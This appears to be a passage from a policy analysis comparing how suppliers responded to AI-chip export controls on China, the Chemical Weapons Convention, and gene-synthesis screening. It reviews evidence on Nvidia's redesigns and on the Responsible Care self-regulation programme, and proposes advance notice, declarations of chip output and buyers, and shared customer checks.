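1. **What does it cost a supplier to cross the line?** If crossing means filling in a form, most suppliers will cross and fill it in. If it means losing a market, they will look for a way to stay below.
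2. **Can the supplier change the controlled property without losing what the buyer wants?** If it can, expect a redesigned product within months. If it can't, expect licence applications, lobbying or withdrawal from the market.
3. **How much revenue lies beyond the line?** The answer limits what a supplier will spend on a redesign.
4. **Does the rule bind rivals equally?** A supplier that expects a rival to take its lost sales has a reason to fight the rule or do the minimum.
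5. **Who is the feared user?** A supplier can turn away a rare criminal and keep nearly all its customers. If officials fear the customer's own government, almost every buyer in that country is suspect.
6. **Did suppliers help write the threshold?** They know which numbers are workable, and also which are easy to get around.
7. **Can anyone check?** Without checks, a supplier can claim to cooperate and do very little.

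| | AI chips for China | Chemicals under the treaty | Gene synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of crossing | Almost certain loss of the sale until 2026 | A declaration and perhaps a short inspection | Staff time to review an order |
| Can the property change? | Yes, often by switching off part of a chip | Rarely, though a company can dilute a mixture | No, the customer chooses the sequence |
| Revenue beyond the line | Billions of dollars a quarter | Very little, while staying outside the treaty put up to $600 million a year at risk | The few orders a company refuses |
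| Rivals bound equally? | American ones yes, Chinese ones no | Nearly, with 193 member countries | No, suppliers outside the consortium can skip screening |
| Feared user | The Chinese state and companies that may help it | A government hiding an arsenal, or a terrorist | A rare criminal |
| Did suppliers help write it? | They advised and commented, but BIS chose the numbers | Yes, over many years | Yes, they wrote their own protocol |
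| Can anyone check? | Specifications easily, use and location barely | Inspectors can, at declared plants | Hardly anyone before the US policy of November 2026 |
| Main response | Redesign | Declare | Screen |

If crossing the threshold puts little burden on a supplier, careless or missing declarations are a bigger concern for the rule-writer than redesign. If the burden is heavy and the property is easy to change, redesign is likely whatever the other answers are.

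Revenue helps explain why the risk of a new rule didn't deter Nvidia. When the H20 came under a licence requirement, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the next quarter alone, according to Capacity Media's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat*. If half of H20 revenue was gross profit, the $4.5 billion charge cost Nvidia about two quarters of profit at the previous quarter's sales of $4.6 billion. It had been selling the chip for over a year, so the redesign probably paid off despite the licence requirement. BIS would have to act within a few months of the first sale to make such a product unprofitable.

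### A forecast for the remote-access rule

The questions also suggest that suppliers will try to stay below the limit in the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop buyers getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". But crossing the rule's limit of 12 million TPP means applying for a licence, while staying below it may take only a separate contract and a separate network, and Chinese demand is large. Suppliers can formally comment only after the rule has taken effect.

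Operators will therefore probably divide their sites. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) already advises companies with several sites to assess whether officials might count them together, and whether to separate the computing they sell to Chinese customers. The Vanguard USA notes that the rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on social media. That exemption will be hard to police, because a chip that recommends videos can be used to train a language model later the same day.

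### What the three cases can separate

The table fits the idea that suppliers follow their incentives, but it also fits other explanations. Chips differ from chemicals and genes on nearly every row, so the table can't show which row matters most. Comparisons within an industry are more useful because they hold some of these differences constant.

A fixed industry culture can't explain why an industry changes its response to controls or why its companies split. Nvidia applied for licences to sell the H200, without reducing its performance, once officials offered case-by-case review, which would be odd if chip companies simply had a more aggressive culture. The chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol and later campaigned for a much stricter treaty. Gene-synthesis companies split in 2009 over whether experts had to review orders. Culture may still affect what a company does when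 a rule is unclear.

Fear of public blame is a more likely explanation. Jennifer Nash found that trade-association codes emerged in industries that the public and government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that a failure to self-regulate often hurts the whole industry. This fits chemicals and gene synthesis, where one company's disaster could discredit all the others. Chip companies have had less reason to fear shared blame, because no disaster linked to sales to China has made the public distrust all chipmakers.

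But cooperating also cost little in both of the industries that feared blame. The three cases therefore don't show whether chemical companies would have supported the treaty if it had cost them a tenth of their sales, or whether Nvidia would have held back the A800 after a public disaster involving its chips.

The effect of a rule's form is even harder to separate from that of incentives, because the form largely determines how much a supplier loses by exceeding the threshold. When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review, it changed the form of the control and gave Nvidia a realistic chance of selling the chip. Either change could explain why Nvidia didn't redesign it. A better test would be an industry that has billions at stake and only has to declare its sales.

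### Responsible Care and the limits of promising to behave

The chemical industry is less consistently cooperative than it looks in the table. The trade association that campaigned for the Chemical Weapons Convention also ran a voluntary environmental programme with a much less impressive record.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt the programme's codes, which contained over 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association expelled no members for falling short in the programme's first decade.

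In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used reports that American plants had to file on their toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The method had three main steps:

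1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol.
2. For each year, they estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that.
3. They combined the plants' scores for each company and compared how much members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for size, public visibility and how dirty the company already was.

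Members improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler models they improved significantly more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That model mostly compares companies before and after they joined or left, and few did so during the study, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. King and Lenox therefore warn against firmly concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement.

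They also found that companies that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to be members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a typical member could truthfully advertise a big improvement without doing better than competitors outside the programme.

A later study was more damning. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of lost progress.

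The programme seems to have done better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that participation made them less likely. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company's reputation, while slightly higher emissions usually don't, so fear of blame may have improved only the conduct outsiders were likely to notice. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. Companies could therefore get some of the protection they wanted without cutting pollution any faster.

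Outside auditing isn't enough by itself, because an auditor can confirm that a plant has a pollution plan but can't make the plan ambitious. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible effect on emissions across 821 plants. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

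King and Lenox contrast the programme with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which could pass its findings to a government regulator and did so twice. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The chemical treaty is also backed by national laws and inspectors, which probably explain companies' declarations better than the industry's good intentions do. The same test would be hard to run on gene-synthesis companies, because they don't have to publish anything comparable to the emissions reports.

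### Did Nvidia start cooperating in November 2026?

Nvidia's conduct in 2026 also complicates the contrast. On November 3, the Financial Times reported that the company had told cloud providers to do at least 51 per cent of their business with customers outside China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that sales staff apparently passed this on without any official document. The quota covers only future contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that Nvidia introduced it over the summer and has more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips this year. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the quota, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

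A quota based on shares still allows a lot of Chinese business. A provider with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies. Those chips would have a total TPP of about 78 million, more than six times the level at which the new BIS rule requires a licence.

Legal caution is the most plausible reason for the quota. BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now claims that supplying chips to foreign data centres for this purpose has been illegal since 2023, a position that The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as retroactive. If Nvidia foresaw this, it had good reason to want fewer partners that depended on Chinese customers. The quota may also have cost Nvidia little, because its chips were scarce. Tom's Hardware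 reports that even Nvidia's older servers had tripled in value.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company was no longer shipping H200s and other licensed chips of the same generation to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of them there in the previous quarter, and that Kress gave no reason for stopping.

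Beijing had already closed much of this market by withholding approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to The Indian Express, which cites Reuters for the number. Those chips can't all be part of the $2.4 billion, because they would have sold for $4,000 each, far less than the much weaker H20 cost in 2024. Either Nvidia hadn't recorded most of them as sales in that quarter or the count is wrong. American lawmakers were also pressing Nvidia to stop selling, but it is hard to give the company much credit for giving up sales of chips that its customers mostly couldn't import.

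The same day, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Its three members will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts, and the company's compliance teams will report to them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia forms board committee to oversee national security, export controls* notes that the announcement came a day after the government announced tighter limits, and days after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned amid a scandal that raised questions about oversight of the company's exports. The committee could help stop smuggling, but it has no obvious reason to block a chip cut down to fit the limits.

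Meanwhile, Nvidia was still preparing to deliver the RTX Pro 5500. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) describes renting abroad and buying compliant cards as China's two ways to get Nvidia's computing power. Nvidia restricted the rentals, which had become legally risky, but kept taking orders for the cards, which it considers lawful to sell. Both decisions are roughly what we would predict from the seven questions.

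The best evidence of cooperation is the report that Nvidia paused its rack for 256 of these cards while it waited for guidance from Washington and Beijing. A decision to forgo a profitable sale that both governments allowed would be stronger evidence.

### What chip controls could borrow

Export controls depend on things that officials mostly can't verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three: who uses a chip after its sale, whether someone has diverted it through a third country, and whether a buyer is combining many slower chips. Practices from the chemical and gene-synthesis industries could help with all three, and with the delay in responding to new products.

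#### Advance notice of products near a threshold

BIS already tried requiring notice through the NAC notification, and Nvidia designed its next chips to fall below the band that required it. A trigger based on the die would be harder to avoid. If a product for China used the same die as a controlled chip, the supplier would have to notify BIS 60 days before selling it, however slow the product was. Nvidia released nine cut-down products in about three years, so BIS could handle the workload.

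The best objection is that notice achieves little unless officials have grounds to block the product. If the product meets the published rule, officials would have to apply an unpublished one to block it. BIS could reduce this problem by publishing the tests it would run during the 60 days and the results that would lead it to require a licence. Suppliers would then design for the tests, but a test of how fast a chip trains a real model is harder to satisfy with a minor design change than a limit on one specification.

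#### Declarations of output and buyers

Chip companies could declare how many AI chips they make and who buys them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres. The registry would support a more ambitious scheme in which a security processor attached to each AI chip could prove how the owner had used the chip.

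The registry could start without that technology. Chips are in some ways easier to track than chemicals, because few factories can make the best ones, each can carry a serial number, and they aren't used up. Buyers' reports would provide figures to compare with exporters' declarations. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If exporters declared 50,000 chips for Malaysia and data centres reported only 42,000, investigators would know to look for the other 8,000. Power use offers a rough check on both figures, though Ansari warns that it can't show whether a data centre is training AI or, say, running climate simulations.

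Chip declarations would work worst in China, where the US most wants information. Inspectors can visit chemical plants there because China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but China has no similar duty to account for American chips. Declarations could therefore track chips only as far as the Chinese border. They would be more useful in the countries through which smugglers send chips.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. Exempting them looks risky now that Chinese companies have reportedly ordered 10 million workstation cards built on a gaming processor. A registry should cover anyone who buys such cards in bulk, even if each card is below the export threshold.

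#### Shared customer checks

Under the new BIS rule, chip exporters need records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter has to resolve before shipping, as National Law Review explains. But each data centre checks its customers separately, and a customer can divide its business among several.

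Suppose a Chinese company rents 11 million TPP from each of five unconnected providers. Each rental is under the 12 million limit, but together they give the company 55 million TPP, 1.7 times as much as the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3. The separate sites would be poorly suited to training one large model, but they would work well for serving users or running many small experiments.

Ansari describes a proposal for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. A neutral body could add up the totals from all providers. It would tell a provider only whether a new order would take the customer over the limit, so competitors wouldn't see one another's customer lists.

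The main objection is that turning away the feared users might lose a cloud provider in Malaysia its biggest customers, whereas a gene-synthesis company that screens carefully loses only a handful of orders. A voluntary register would therefore appeal mainly to providers with few Chinese customers. Competition law also limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking a shared code, as King and Lenox point out. Governments would have to make the register compulsory, perhaps by requiring providers to join before they can buy American chips. Even then, it would miss any computing power that Chinese companies rent from providers that use Huawei chips.
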